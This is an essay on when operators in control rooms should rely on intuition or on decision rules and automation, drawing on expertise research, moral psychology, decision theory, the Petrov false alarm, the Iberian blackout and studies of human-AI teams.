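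Another officer had to rescue a semi-conscious woman who was hanging face down from the supports of a highway sign. He thought of the standard harness, pictured his crew fitting it and rejected it because it fastens from the front. He rejected a rescue strap for the same reason. Then he thought of a ladder belt, which fastens from behind, and sent for it, all in less than a minute. But the belt was sized for a firefighter in a thick coat, and the woman slipped through it into the arms of a crew on a ladder below. He realised only afterwards that a simple rope would have been better. People who decide by recognition find an option that seems workable, but they may never think of a better one.

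The study shows how experienced officers make decisions but does not measure how often they are right. It relied on the officers' memories, and the researchers did not set out to check the decisions, though they noticed some errors. One fire, at an oil pumping station, burned for almost a week and was unlike anything the local firefighters had seen. They made more than half of their decisions there by deliberation, mostly in groups. When Klein later examined 25 poor decisions, lack of experience was by far the most common cause.

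### When experience produces skill

Daniel Kahneman came to the subject from the opposite side. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army he assessed candidates for officer training, and he felt that he could foresee how each would do. Results from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless, yet the feeling of insight did not fade. He and Klein expected to disagree about expert intuition, but in 2009 Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, reported that they agreed on most of it. They concluded that skilled intuition develops only under two conditions:

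- The environment offers reliable cues, meaning stable links between what a person can notice and what happens next.
- The person has had long practice, with feedback that is quick and clear.

Both conditions hold for nurses in newborn intensive care, some of whom could tell that a baby had a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it. The nurses could not at first explain how they knew. Researchers questioned them about particular cases and identified the cues they had used, several of which were not yet in the medical literature. Long-range political forecasting lacks reliable cues, and even highly educated specialists did no better at it than untrained newspaper readers.

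Feedback can also reinforce a mistaken intuition. Kahneman and Klein retell the case of an early twentieth-century doctor who seemed able to sense which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues and did not wash his hands in between, so he infected them and made his predictions come true.

The doctor was presumably confident, but confidence is a poor guide. People cannot tell from how a hunch feels whether it comes from skill or from a misleading shortcut. Their confidence depends largely on how consistent the information is, even when it is flimsy or repetitive. Skill in one task also may not extend to another, a pattern that Kahneman and Klein call fractionated expertise. An auditor may be excellent with accounts receivable and poor at spotting fraud. An operator who has seen thousands of evenings may forecast the evening peak in demand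 very well, but have no skill at judging a collapse of the whole grid because they have never seen one. The dispatchers who expected the runaway cars at Commerce to roll to a stop probably had little practice with runaways.

### Reading the world or checking the displays

Fire officers see the smoke and feel the roof under their feet, whereas control room staff mostly see screens. In *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world*, Mosier (2009) uses the example of aircraft to argue that this difference changes the task. Early pilots judged height, distance and weather by eye, and airmail pilots followed railroad tracks. Modern pilots have precise instruments, so much of their work is checking that the displays agree with one another and with what the aircraft should be doing. Mosier calls the older aim correspondence, or accuracy about the world, and the newer one coherence, or consistency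 among the data.

She thinks intuition is bad at checking coherence because one small inconsistency can be fatal and may not look wrong. In 1992 the crew of an Airbus A320 approaching Strasbourg apparently wanted to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees. The control unit was in a different mode, in which the same two digits meant a descent of 3,300 feet per minute, and the aircraft hit a mountain. Experience can make such errors harder to catch. In simulator studies, pilots who had shut down an engine remembered seeing several indicators that confirmed it was on fire, although those indicators had never appeared. In another experiment, pilots under time pressure checked less information and diagnosed problems less accurately.

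Operators can develop good intuitions about screens, and Mosier goes too far if she means that nobody can. A familiar sequence of alarms is a cue like any other, and an operator who sees it every week learns what usually follows. Mosier's warning applies best to unusual combinations of readings, which are also what operators face in a disaster. Displays can also agree with each other when the situation is unsafe. As she notes, a landing can be perfectly coherent on the instruments while a truck is stalled on the runway.

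### Does moral intuition meet the conditions?

Four hunches that a grid operator might have show where the conditions hold and where they fail.

| The operator's hunch | Are there reliable cues? | Is there practice with clear feedback? |
|---|---|---|
| Demand will peak early tonight | Yes, such as the weather and the day of the week | Yes, every evening |
| This reading is wrong | Usually, in how it fits with other readings | Often, once a technician checks the sensor |
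| This fault will bring down the whole grid | Probably, but in rare combinations | Very little outside a simulator |
| This district should lose power first | For who is at risk, but not for how much each person's risk should count | None that settles the question |

More practice would improve the operator's hunch about the grid, but it might not improve the one about which district to cut off. Suppose the operator cuts off a district and a patient on a ventilator dies. The death does not show that the operator should have cut off the other district instead. A simulator could supply plenty of dilemmas, but its designers would have to decide which answers to count as right.

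Operators do get reactions to their choices, but these can mislead them much as the typhoid cases misled the doctor. If only one district's residents know whom to telephone, the operator hears complaints only when cutting off that district. After some years the operator may become strongly reluctant to cut it off and mistake this reluctance for a moral insight. Long service alone is therefore little evidence that an operator's moral intuitions are right, although this does not prove that they are wrong.

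The psychologist Joshua Greene reaches a similar conclusion by another route. In "Beyond Point-and-Shoot Morality" (2014), he compares moral thinking to a camera with automatic settings and a manual mode. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Genes, culture and personal experience shape our fast moral reactions.
2. We can expect these reactions to work well only on the kinds of problem that shaped them.
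3. For an unfamiliar problem, a reliable fast reaction would therefore be a kind of miracle.
4. On unfamiliar problems we should rely more on deliberate reasoning.

Greene also thinks fast reactions respond to things that should not matter. In an experiment that he and his colleagues published in 2009, 31 per cent of participants approved of pushing a man off a footbridge to stop a trolley that would otherwise kill five people. When a remote switch dropped the man through a trapdoor instead, 63 per cent approved. The philosopher Selim Berker replies that psychology alone cannot show that the difference between pushing the man and using the switch is morally irrelevant. Someone has to judge that it is, and that judgement may itself rest on intuition.

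The philosopher Peter Railton defends intuition in "The Affective Dog and Its Rational Tale" (2014). He argues that our emotions belong to a flexible learning system, which constantly compares what we expected with what happened and builds up a sense of risks, other people's feelings and whom to trust. A fast reaction to a new case may therefore draw on much relevant experience. He asked his students about a variant of the trolley problem in which you beckon a man onto the track instead of pushing him, and most of them still objected. Railton suggests that such reactions may reflect a sense of what sort of person would do this and whether anyone could trust them, not just an aversion to physical force.

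Both men think good intuitions depend on learning, and they differ mainly over how far that learning extends. Ambulance dispatchers hear frightened people on every shift, so Railton's account gives some reason to take their reactions seriously. It gives less support to the intuitions of a grid operator who never learns how people fared during a power cut. In either job, unease can still be a reason to look again. If cutting off a district feels wrong, the operator may have half-noticed someone the plan leaves out, and a quick check can show whether that is so.

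### Wording, order and who is in danger

Moral intuitions can also change when nothing of moral importance has changed. In 1981 Amos Tversky and Kahneman asked students to imagine a disease that would kill 600 people. Given a choice between saving 200 people for certain and a one-third chance of saving everyone, 72 per cent chose to save the 200. Other students read the same options described in terms of deaths. Only 22 per cent of them accepted 400 certain deaths, and the rest preferred a one-third chance that nobody would die.

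Part of the effect may come from language, because readers can take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200. The psychologist David Mandel reported in 2014 that the effect disappeared when the wording specified exact numbers. This helps to explain the students' answers, but an operator under pressure could misread a screen in the same way. Whoever decides to show homes that stay connected on the screen, rather than homes cut off, may be influencing the operator's choice.

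Expertise in ethics gives little protection against being swayed by the order in which moral dilemmas are presented. In a 2012 paper, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman compared 324 professional philosophers with other academics and with people outside universities. The order of the dilemmas shifted the answers of all three groups by similar amounts. It also affected which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards. In a follow-up published in 2015, order still affected philosophers' answers when the researchers made them pause and reflect first. This counts against trusting quick moral reactions, but it is also a problem for Greene's view, because deliberate reasoning did not remove the effect. Language models have a similar weakness, since their answers can change when somebody relabels the options.

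A simulation of remotely piloted aircraft comes closer to the operator's situation. In *Trolley dilemma in the sky*, Christen, Narvaez and colleagues put 172 civilian students and 75 US Air Force cadets at the controls. In the military version, a missile was already on its way when the pilot learned from a message that the five supposed terrorists at the target were friendly soldiers. In the firefighting version, five firefighters appeared where a water missile was about to land. The pilot had ten seconds to redirect the missile, but doing so would kill one other person. That person was a peer in one mission, a commander in the next and a member of the pilot's family in the last. A control group photographed people in a park instead.

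Fewer pilots redirected the missile as the single victim became more important to them, and those who did redirect it took longer to decide. Civilians sacrificed the family member more often in the firefighting version than in the military one, but the cadets' choices did not differ significantly between the two. Everyone met the victims in the same order, so repetition may explain some of the decline, but probably not all of it, because the civilians who only took photographs showed no such trend.

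Reluctance to kill a relative is hardly a defect in a person, but an operator acts on behalf of the public. If the operator's parents live in one of two districts that might lose power, a strong feeling that their district should be spared is a reason to hand the decision to a colleague. The effect of context is harder to defend, because soldiers and firefighters both accept danger as part of their work and the missile would kill five of them in either version.

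### Petrov's false alarm

Stanislav Petrov is the best-known example of an operator whose intuition was right when the machine was wrong. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, he was in command of a Soviet early-warning bunker south of Moscow (Forden, Podvig and Postol, *False alarm, nuclear danger*, 2000). A satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. The computer rated the warning's reliability as "highest". According to the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013), his instructions were to rely on the computer and report a strike, but he telephoned army headquarters and reported a malfunction. He knew he was right only 23 minutes later, when nothing had exploded. The satellite had mistaken sunlight on clouds for missile launches (RFE/RL).

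The reasons Petrov gave over the years were mostly about evidence. Five missiles seemed too few for an American attack. He did not entirely trust the satellite system, which was new, and radar showed no missiles. He was also suspicious because the alarm had passed 28 or 29 separate checks, and he was not sure that was possible in the circumstances.

There is a further reason for doubt, which applies to any alarm about a very rare event. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the chance of an attack on a given night is 1 in 1,000,000. The detector never misses an attack, but it gives a false alarm on 1 peaceful night in 1,000. In a million nights we would then expect one real attack and about 1,000 false alarms:

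P(attack given alarm) = 0.000001 / (0.000001 + 0.001 × 0.999999) ≈ 0.001

Even with a detector that never misses an attack, an alarm would mean an attack only about 1 time in 1,000. If radar would miss a real attack 1 time in 10 and never reports missiles that are not there, silence from the radar operators would lower the chance to about 1 in 10,000. The four later launches on Petrov's screen added much less evidence than they seemed to, because they came from the same satellite system, and whatever caused one false alarm could cause more.

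Petrov himself put the odds that the alarm was real at 50-50. His estimate was not necessarily wrong, because those odds depend heavily on how likely an attack was before the alarm, and relations between the superpowers were very tense that autumn. If the chance beforehand were 1 in 1,000, an alarm from the same detector would mean an attack about half the time.

When the odds are even, the evidence does not settle what to do. Somebody has to judge whether reporting a false attack would be worse than dismissing a real one, and that is partly a moral question. Petrov's own accounts differ on whether he considered it. The Times of Israel's *I realized that I had to make some kind of decision* reports that he told the Associated Press he had no time to think about starting a world war and "had to decide how reliable the information sent by the computer was". But TIME quotes him as saying in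 2015 that he did not want to be responsible for starting one. Most of what he described was sound reasoning about evidence. The moral part may have been his willingness to take the blame for a mistake. He told the BBC that nobody would have criticised him if he had passed the warning on.

Petrov's hunch also fits Kahneman and Klein's conditions better than it first appears. He had never seen a nuclear attack and could not have learned to recognise one, but he knew the equipment. Chatham House attributes his gut feeling to his experience of how patchy the Soviet warning systems were. His skill was in judging those systems, and operators get far more practice at that than at recognising an attack.

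It is doubtful that Petrov prevented a war. According to the website Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2022), a warning could trigger only a preliminary command, which readied the forces to retaliate but did not launch anything. Russia's mission to the United Nations has also insisted that no decision to use nuclear weapons could rest on a single source. The mission had an interest in saying so, and Soviet leaders at the time were unusually afraid of a surprise attack. Still, a warning from Petrov would have had to pass through several people and procedures before a launch.

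His success is also weak evidence that operators generally judge well, since an officer who dismissed every alarm without looking at it would have been right that night too. Other Soviet forces had judged badly earlier that month, when they shot down a South Korean airliner, killing 269 people, and said they had taken it for a military plane. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser with some of the navy's most advanced equipment, shot down an Iranian Airbus after making a similar mistake.

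Petrov's case proves that a person can stop an error that the computer and the written instructions would both have passed on. But he believed that his colleagues, who were professional soldiers trained to obey orders, would have reported an attack. If he was right, the outcome depended on who was on duty.

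## What is the decision-theoretic case against judgement at the desk?

If the outcome of a crisis depends on who is on duty, the people at risk have reason to want a more consistent way of deciding. Decision theory, the study of how a rational person would choose, offers a procedure that gives the same answer on every shift. Once someone has put numbers on how likely each outcome is and how bad it would be, choosing an action takes only arithmetic, which computers do faster and more reliably than operators.

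### Expected utility

The procedure is to choose the option with the highest expected utility. Utility is a number for how good or bad an outcome is in the eyes of whoever is choosing. An option's expected utility is the average over its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities (p):

EU(option) = p₁ × u(outcome 1) + p₂ × u(outcome 2) + …

The dam engineer can flood a few farms or keep the gates shut and risk the town. Suppose the engineer counts the flooded farms as a loss of 1 and a failure of the dam as a loss of 500. The engineer should then open the gates if the chance of failure is above 1 in 500. At 1 in 1,000, keeping the gates shut has an expected loss of 0.5, so they should stay shut. At 1 in 100, the expected loss is 5, so the engineer should open them.

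John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 how to get numbers like these from a person's attitude to gambles. If a grid operator is indifferent between cutting off one district for certain and a 1-in-20 chance of a regional blackout, the cut counts as one-twentieth as bad as the blackout. The method works for anyone whose preferences satisfy four conditions, or axioms, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets out:

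- **Completeness.** Of any two options, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity.** If A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- **Continuity.** No outcome is so terrible that the person would refuse every gamble that risks it, however small the chance.
- **Independence.** If two gambles share the same chance of the same outcome, that shared part makes no difference to which gamble is better.

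Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that people who satisfy all four choose as if they were maximising expected utility, and that nobody else does.

The usual defence of transitivity is that breaking it costs money. A company that would pay to move a power cut from North to East, then from East to South, then from South back to North would pay three times and still have the power cut in North. Continuity also looks sensible. An operator who refused to accept any chance of a regional blackout would have to cut people off every day, because the chance is never zero.

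People often violate independence. In a puzzle that the economist Maurice Allais introduced in the early 1950s, many prefer a certain $2,400 to a gamble with a 33 per cent chance of $2,500, a 66 per cent chance of $2,400 and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Yet they also prefer a 33 per cent chance of $2,500 to a 34 per cent chance of $2,400. Removing a 66 per cent chance of $2,400 from both options in the first pair gives the second pair, so independence rules out this combination of preferences. The philosopher Lara Buchak has developed a theory that permits it. An operator who gives up a lot to be certain that nobody dies may therefore depart from expected utility without being unreasonable.

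### The cost of inconsistency

Suppose that on Monday an operator cuts power to 10,000 homes to avoid one expected death, such as a 1-in-1,000 risk to each of 1,000 people. On Tuesday, in similar conditions, the same operator accepts one expected death to avoid cutting power to 2,000 homes.

| | Monday | Tuesday | Both days |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the operator did | 10,000 homes cut off, no expected deaths | No homes cut off, 1 expected death | 10,000 homes cut off, 1 expected death |
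| The reverse | No homes cut off, 1 expected death | 2,000 homes cut off, no expected deaths | 2,000 homes cut off, 1 expected death |

Reversing both choices leaves the same expected number of deaths and 8,000 fewer homes without power. Each choice may look defensible on its own, and an operator who deals with one emergency at a time will probably never notice the avoidable outages.

The operator weighed power cuts against deaths inconsistently on the two days. Let *w* be the number of homes without power that is as bad as one expected death. Monday's choice makes sense only if *w* is at least 10,000, and Tuesday's only if *w* is at most 2,000. Anyone who uses the same value of *w* for every choice, as a program would, avoids this inconsistency.

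However, any fixed value will do for this purpose. If *w* is above 10,000, the operator should cut power on both days, leaving 12,000 homes dark and nobody expected to die. If it is below 2,000, the operator should cut power on neither day and accept two expected deaths. Even an operator who would let a hundred people die to keep one street lit could be consistent. The axioms only require that preferences fit together, so a person still has to supply the weights. A computer could estimate them from surveys or past decisions, but someone would still have to decide that those surveys or decisions should be followed.

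The operator might also reply that the two days were not alike. If Tuesday was freezing, a home without power mattered more. This is a fair answer if the operator would draw the same distinction next time. But if any difference between two cases could justify a different choice, nobody could ever be inconsistent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises this problem for the theory as a whole.

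Another objection is to completeness. A company's board may be unable to say exactly how many homes without power are as bad as a death, and philosophers who think that options can be on a par would not expect it to. The board could instead agree on a range for *w*, such as 5,000 to 20,000. Every value in that range favours cutting off the 2,000 homes on Tuesday, which settles that case but leaves Monday's, with 10,000 homes, open.

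An incomplete ranking can therefore still settle many cases, but it does not justify the waste. If the range ran from 1,000 to 20,000, each of the operator's original choices would be permissible alone, but together they would still leave 8,000 homes dark with no benefit. To avoid this, Tuesday's operator has to know how Monday's open case was settled, which is difficult when different people work the two shifts.

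### Variation between operators

Two operators can produce the same waste even if each is consistent. Monday's operator might always treat one expected death as equal to 12,000 homes without power, and Tuesday's as equal to 1,500. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein call such unwanted variation "noise" in their 2021 book *Noise*. They describe an insurance company that asked its underwriters to set premiums for the same cases. Executives expected two underwriters to differ by about 10 per cent, but the median difference was 55 per cent.

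Noise is useful to study in moral trade-offs because it can be measured without agreeing on the right answer. A grid company could give all its operators the same ten simulated emergencies and see how much their choices differ. Some operators may be more willing in general to cut power, some may react differently to particular cases, and the same operator may choose differently when tired. Any of these differences would make a resident's safety depend partly on which operator is on duty or how tired that operator is.

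A fixed rule removes this variation but may replace it with a shared mistake. Kahneman and his colleagues use a standard formula in which the average squared error equals the square of the bias plus the square of the noise. Suppose, for illustration, that the right value of *w* is 5,000. Two operators who use 2,000 and 8,000 are each wrong by 3,000, so their average squared error is 9 million. A rule that makes everyone use 10,000 has no noise, but its squared error is 25 million. Uniformity helps only if the rule is reasonably good, though a shared mistake is easier to find and correct.

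### Choosing without knowing your place

Someone who has to set the weights may favour their own side. The economist John Harsanyi proposed a way to prevent this in the 1950s, and claimed that it leads to a definite formula. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A moral choice between policies should be impartial.
2. To choose impartially, imagine that you have an equal chance of being anyone the policy affects, with that person's own preferences.
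3. A rational person who faces a risk maximises expected utility.
4. You would therefore choose the policy with the highest average utility. When the number of people is fixed, this is also the policy with the highest total.

Suppose 600 people live in North and 400 in South, and one district must lose power. Most residents would lose 1 unit of utility in a power cut, but a ventilator user would lose 100, and all five ventilator users live in South. The total loss would be 600 if North were cut off and 395 + 500 = 895 if South were. If you had an equal chance of being any of the 1,000 residents, your expected loss would be 0.6 with North cut off and 0.895 with South cut off, so you would want the operator to cut off North, although more people live there.

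Setting the figure of 100 requires comparing how bad a power cut is for different people. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's method compares outcomes only for one person, so Harsanyi's imaginary observer has to make the comparison between people. Harsanyi conceded that his axioms do not force all observers to agree, but claimed that they would agree if they knew enough about people's psychology, biology and culture. Operators and planners do not know that much, so somebody has to judge how the harms compare.

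The economist Peter Diamond raised a different objection in 1967. Suppose a shortage forces the company to cut off one of two districts, North or South, every evening for a month. The districts are the same size, and neither has ventilator users. If every evening without power is equally bad, cutting off North every time does no more total harm than taking turns. Harsanyi's observer would therefore be indifferent between the two schedules, but residents of North would prefer taking turns. Even for a single evening, tossing a coin gives both districts a fair chance of keeping their power, unlike simply picking North. Companies that rotate outages act on a similar idea of fairness.

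Harsanyi answered in 1975 that "the great lottery of (pre-)life" had already given everyone an equal chance of being anyone. *Generalized Utilitarianism and Harsanyi's Impartial Observer Theorem* (Grant, Kajii and colleagues, 2009) traces the dispute to whether such accidents of birth are worth as much as real chances in life. It is hard to see why, on the tenth evening, an imaginary chance of having been born in South should compensate people in North for having no chance of electricity that night.

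Grant and colleagues show how to build fairness into a formula, so Diamond's objection does not rule formulas out. The observer applies a function that rises ever more slowly, such as a square root, to each person's expected utility and then averages the results. Keeping power has a utility of 1 and losing it has a utility of 0. If the company picks North, half the people have an expected utility of 0 and half have 1, so the average of the square roots is 0.5. If it tosses a coin, everyone has an expected utility of 0.5, so the coin toss scores higher, with an average of √0.5, or about 0.71.

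### Committing before the pressure starts

Harsanyi's observer has no personal stake in either district, but an operator in an emergency may have parents living in South and must also deal with alarms. In the simulated missile missions, pilots became less willing to redirect the missile when the person it would kill was a relative. Someone who writes the rule before an emergency has no alarms to deal with and does not yet know whose relatives will be in danger.

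Decision theorists often use the story of Ulysses to discuss this kind of commitment. Ulysses wants to hear the sirens sing and still get home. He predicts that the song will make him want to stay on their island for ever, so he orders his crew to tie him to the mast. A power company that predicts its operators will panic or show favouritism has a similar reason to limit what they can do at the desk.

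But Ulysses expects to learn nothing useful from the sirens, whereas an emergency brings new facts. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that someone who maximises expected utility will always look at free evidence before deciding. Decision theory therefore favours waiting to decide, unless the delay is harmful or the person will handle the evidence badly. Commitment makes most sense where pressure is likely to distort the operator's values, and least where the operator will know important things that the planner could not.

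An early decision is not always impartial either. Unlike Harsanyi's observer, the planner knows which district they live in and which districts have residents who complain to newspapers.

### Decisions that take seconds

Some decisions are needed too quickly for anyone to make them at the time. Alternating current in Europe completes 50 cycles a second, or 50 hertz (Hz). When a large power station fails, demand exceeds supply, the remaining generators slow down and the frequency falls. If it falls too far, generators disconnect to protect themselves and the grid collapses. To prevent this, automatic relays cut off customers when the frequency falls to set levels.

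In continental Europe, the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/2196* (2017) requires disconnection to start at 49 Hz with 5 per cent of a country's load and reach 45 per cent by 48 Hz, in at least six steps. If the frequency were falling by 1 Hz a second, the relays would have one second to cut off nearly half the country's demand. People can decide beforehand which lines to disconnect first, but cannot review the list once the frequency is falling.

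The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025 shows how little time operators can have. More than 50 million people lost power, some for as long as 16 hours, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. A 49-member expert panel investigated. The timeline below draws on the magazine's account and on *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), a briefing from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators.

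| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:03 to 12:22 | Power swings back and forth across the grid in two episodes. Operators in Spain and France calm the swings, but their measures also raise the voltage |
| 12:32:00 | The voltage starts to climb at many points in Spain |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects because of high voltage, and the grid loses 355 MW of generation |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnect, removing 727 MW |
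| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in several provinces disconnect, removing 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to fall out of step with the rest of Europe, and the frequency drops. Automatic load shedding cuts off customers |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France stops carrying power, and the system collapses |

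The peninsula's grid began to lose synchronism with the rest of Europe's only 22 seconds after the failure near Granada. Each plant that disconnected had been helping to hold the voltage down, so each loss pushed it higher and made further losses more likely.

Spain had shunt reactors, large coils that lower the voltage, at many points on the grid. They could have helped, but only about 58 per cent of their capacity was connected at 12:32. Operators had disconnected some of them minutes earlier, when the swings made the voltage dip. Reconnecting them took several manual steps, and there was no time. The panel recommends automatic control, and this is a good case for it because switching on a reactor sacrifices nobody and so requires little moral judgement.

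Load shedding was automatic, and it also failed to prevent the collapse. It worked as intended, but its designers had prepared for a shortage of generation, and the cause this time was excessive voltage. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, said that its defence systems had acted as planned but could not contain an incident of this kind. A Spanish government report suggested that load shedding may have made matters worse, according to Industrial News' *Iberia blackout caused by ‘overvoltage’ and ‘chain reaction’ says Spain*. That is plausible, because cutting off customers reduces the load on the lines, which raises their voltage. Speed can be a conclusive reason to let a machine act, but the result still depends on what its designers foresaw.

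In many emergencies, people also have longer to decide. ENTSO-E's *Grid Incident in Czech Republic on 4 July 2025* (2025) describes a sequence of events that lasted about eight minutes and ended with the loss of about 28 per cent of consumption in the national operator's area. At Commerce, the dispatchers had 16 minutes between when they first expected the cars to stop by themselves and when they chose a track.

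Even in Spain, operators had time for judgement before and after the 22 seconds. ENTSO-E's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025) records that a generating unit in Andalusia became unavailable the evening before the blackout, and that Red Eléctrica assessed the risk in the morning and decided not to replace the unit for the rest of the day. After the blackout, engineers worked until about four the next morning to restore the Spanish transmission system. How much safety margin to pay for and whom to reconnect first can both be moral questions, and operators don't have to answer them in seconds.

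### What the model leaves out

Calculating expected utility requires a list of possible outcomes, and whoever drew up the list may have missed one. Decision theorists call this unawareness. The earlier example of a school gym that has become a flood shelter is a simple case. In a less obvious case, the Iberian panel found that load-shedding schemes often disconnect solar generation along with customers, so a plan that once relieved a shortage can now remove power the grid needs.

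A person at the desk may not see the omission either. Grid companies could not monitor most small rooftop systems in Spain, so an operator who approved every disconnection by hand would have had no more information about their output than the relays had. Human judgement helps here only when the operator has information that the program lacks.

Sometimes the operator can pass that information on to the program. If a ventilator user has moved from South to North, the operator can correct the record and let the program recalculate. The shelter is a harder case, because the program has no weight for shelters. A cautious designer could make it allow for unlisted outcomes and flag unfamiliar situations for human help, but somebody would still have to decide how much the shelter should count, and that will probably be the operator if the cut is due in ten minutes.

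### Choosing the rule or choosing at the desk

Most of these objections show that people must make a moral choice somewhere, without showing that the operator must make it during the emergency.

| Objection | Does it support human choice at the desk? |
|---|---|
| Consistency does not settle the weights | No. The people who write the rule can set them, and leaving them to each operator would bring back the inconsistency |
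| Some options cannot be ranked | Only when the rule leaves a case open and there is no time to consult anyone else. Otherwise a council can set a priority beforehand, or the company can draw lots |
| A fair chance matters as well as the total | No. A rota or a lottery provides it more reliably than an operator's discretion |
| The model leaves something out | Yes, if the operator can see what is missing and has time to act on it |

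The objection about weights holds even if operators judge worse than machines, because it concerns where the values come from. But the case for letting operators correct omissions depends on how well they judge. An operator who can skip the shelter's turn in the rota can also use that power to favour the district where their parents live.

Suppose a program misses something important in 1 emergency out of 100. Operators notice and correct 80 per cent of these omissions, but they also override the program needlessly in 5 per cent of the other cases. Over 100 emergencies, they would make about 5 needless overrides and 0.8 useful corrections, a ratio of roughly six to one. Letting operators override the program would then reduce total harm only if an uncorrected omission were more than about six times as harmful as a needless override.

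## Does adding a human improve automated decisions?

The balance between useful corrections and needless overrides depends on how often the machine is wrong. Checking also takes time, which can do harm of its own. A human check therefore reduces total harm only when

machine error rate × share of errors caught × harm avoided > rate of correct outputs × share wrongly overridden × harm caused + cost of delay

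Suppose a wrong decision does 100 units of harm, whether the machine or the operator makes it. The operator catches half of the machine's errors and overrides 2 per cent of its correct outputs, and the delay does another 0.2 units of harm per decision.

| Machine's error rate | Harm the check avoids | Harm the check adds | Does the check pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 × 0.5 × 100 = 0.5 | 0.99 × 0.02 × 100 + 0.2 = 2.18 | No |
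| 10% | 0.10 × 0.5 × 100 = 5 | 0.90 × 0.02 × 100 + 0.2 = 2.0 | Yes |

An operator whose skill stays the same improves decisions if the machine's error rate is above the break-even point of a little over 4 per cent, and makes them worse if it is below.

If each mistake the operator caught would have done 1,000 units of harm instead of 100, the check would do more good than harm even at a 1 per cent error rate, by 5 units to 2.18.

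The operator also does not have to check every case. Suppose the machine with the 1 per cent error rate makes all its mistakes in a tenth of cases, and the operator can recognise those cases as unusual. The machine's error rate there is 10 per cent, so checking only those cases is worthwhile. But this works only if operators can tell which cases to check.

### Experts against formulas

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared experts with simple statistical formulas at predicting outcomes such as whether a parolee would reoffend. The formulas did at least as well in nearly all of them. In 2000 William Grove and colleagues combined 136 such studies, mostly from medicine and psychology, and found that the formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, the formulas were clearly more accurate than the experts in 33 to 47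 per cent of the studies and clearly less accurate in only 6 to 16 per cent. More experienced experts did no better against the formulas than less experienced ones.

Meehl allowed for exceptions. A formula might predict that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore the prediction. The school gym that has become a flood shelter is the same kind of exception, because the operator knows a decisive fact that the program lacks. But experts also see exceptions where there are none. These mistakes are the wrongful overrides in the formula for a check, and Grove's results suggest that they often cancel out the benefit of the correct overrides.

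### People and machines together

Meehl and Grove compared experts with formulas, but a control room usually combines the two. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. People working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better.

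Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat people alone by 0.46, but where the AI was better, adding a person lowered its performance by 0.54. In more than 95 per cent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, the arrangement many people imagine in a safe control room.

One group of researchers used the same set-up, with an equally accurate AI, for several tasks. Two of them show the pattern:

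| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in pictures | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and her co-authors suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI. Someone who can hardly tell a fake review from a real one has little basis for deciding when the AI is wrong.

Those experiments mostly predate generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (October 2026) pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI, which had almost no overlap with the earlier set. AI agents did nearly all the searching, reading and data extraction. The pattern was the same. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53, but in the 171 results that also tested the AI alone, they fell 0.35 short of whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

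Some of that shortfall may be a statistical effect, because the better of two noisy scores tends to overstate true performance. Leaving out unusual experiments also reduced the shortfall to 0.20. But the loss can be large in individual studies. In a 2024 trial that *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes, the median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76 per cent for doctors using OpenAI's GPT-4, 74 per cent for doctors without it and 92 per cent for GPT-4 alone.

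The 2026 analysis also linked better results to dividing a task between people and AI, so that each handles a different part. This is a correlation, and the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways. It is still a reason to try giving operators a part of the decision that they do well, instead of a veto over all of it.

### Two trials in ambulance dispatch

Few experiments have taken place in working control rooms. Lee, Kim and Chang (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations*, found 18 studies of AI in ambulance dispatch published since 2021, only two of which were randomised trials.

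One trial took place in Copenhagen's emergency dispatch centre. In *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021) tested software that analysed emergency calls and estimated every second the probability that the patient's heart had stopped. When the probability passed a threshold, the software generated an alert. It displayed a random half of these alerts conspicuously on the dispatcher's screen and hid the rest. Dispatchers who saw an alert could ignore it or follow it by immediately sending an ambulance and a vehicle with a doctor.

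The main analysis covered 654 confirmed cardiac arrests that the software had detected. Dispatchers recognised 93.1 per cent of them when they saw the alert and 90.5 per cent when they did not, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They were no faster at recognising arrests with the alert either, although it came about 20 seconds before they recognised the arrest. In 22 cases the dispatcher missed the arrest even though a correct alert was on the screen.

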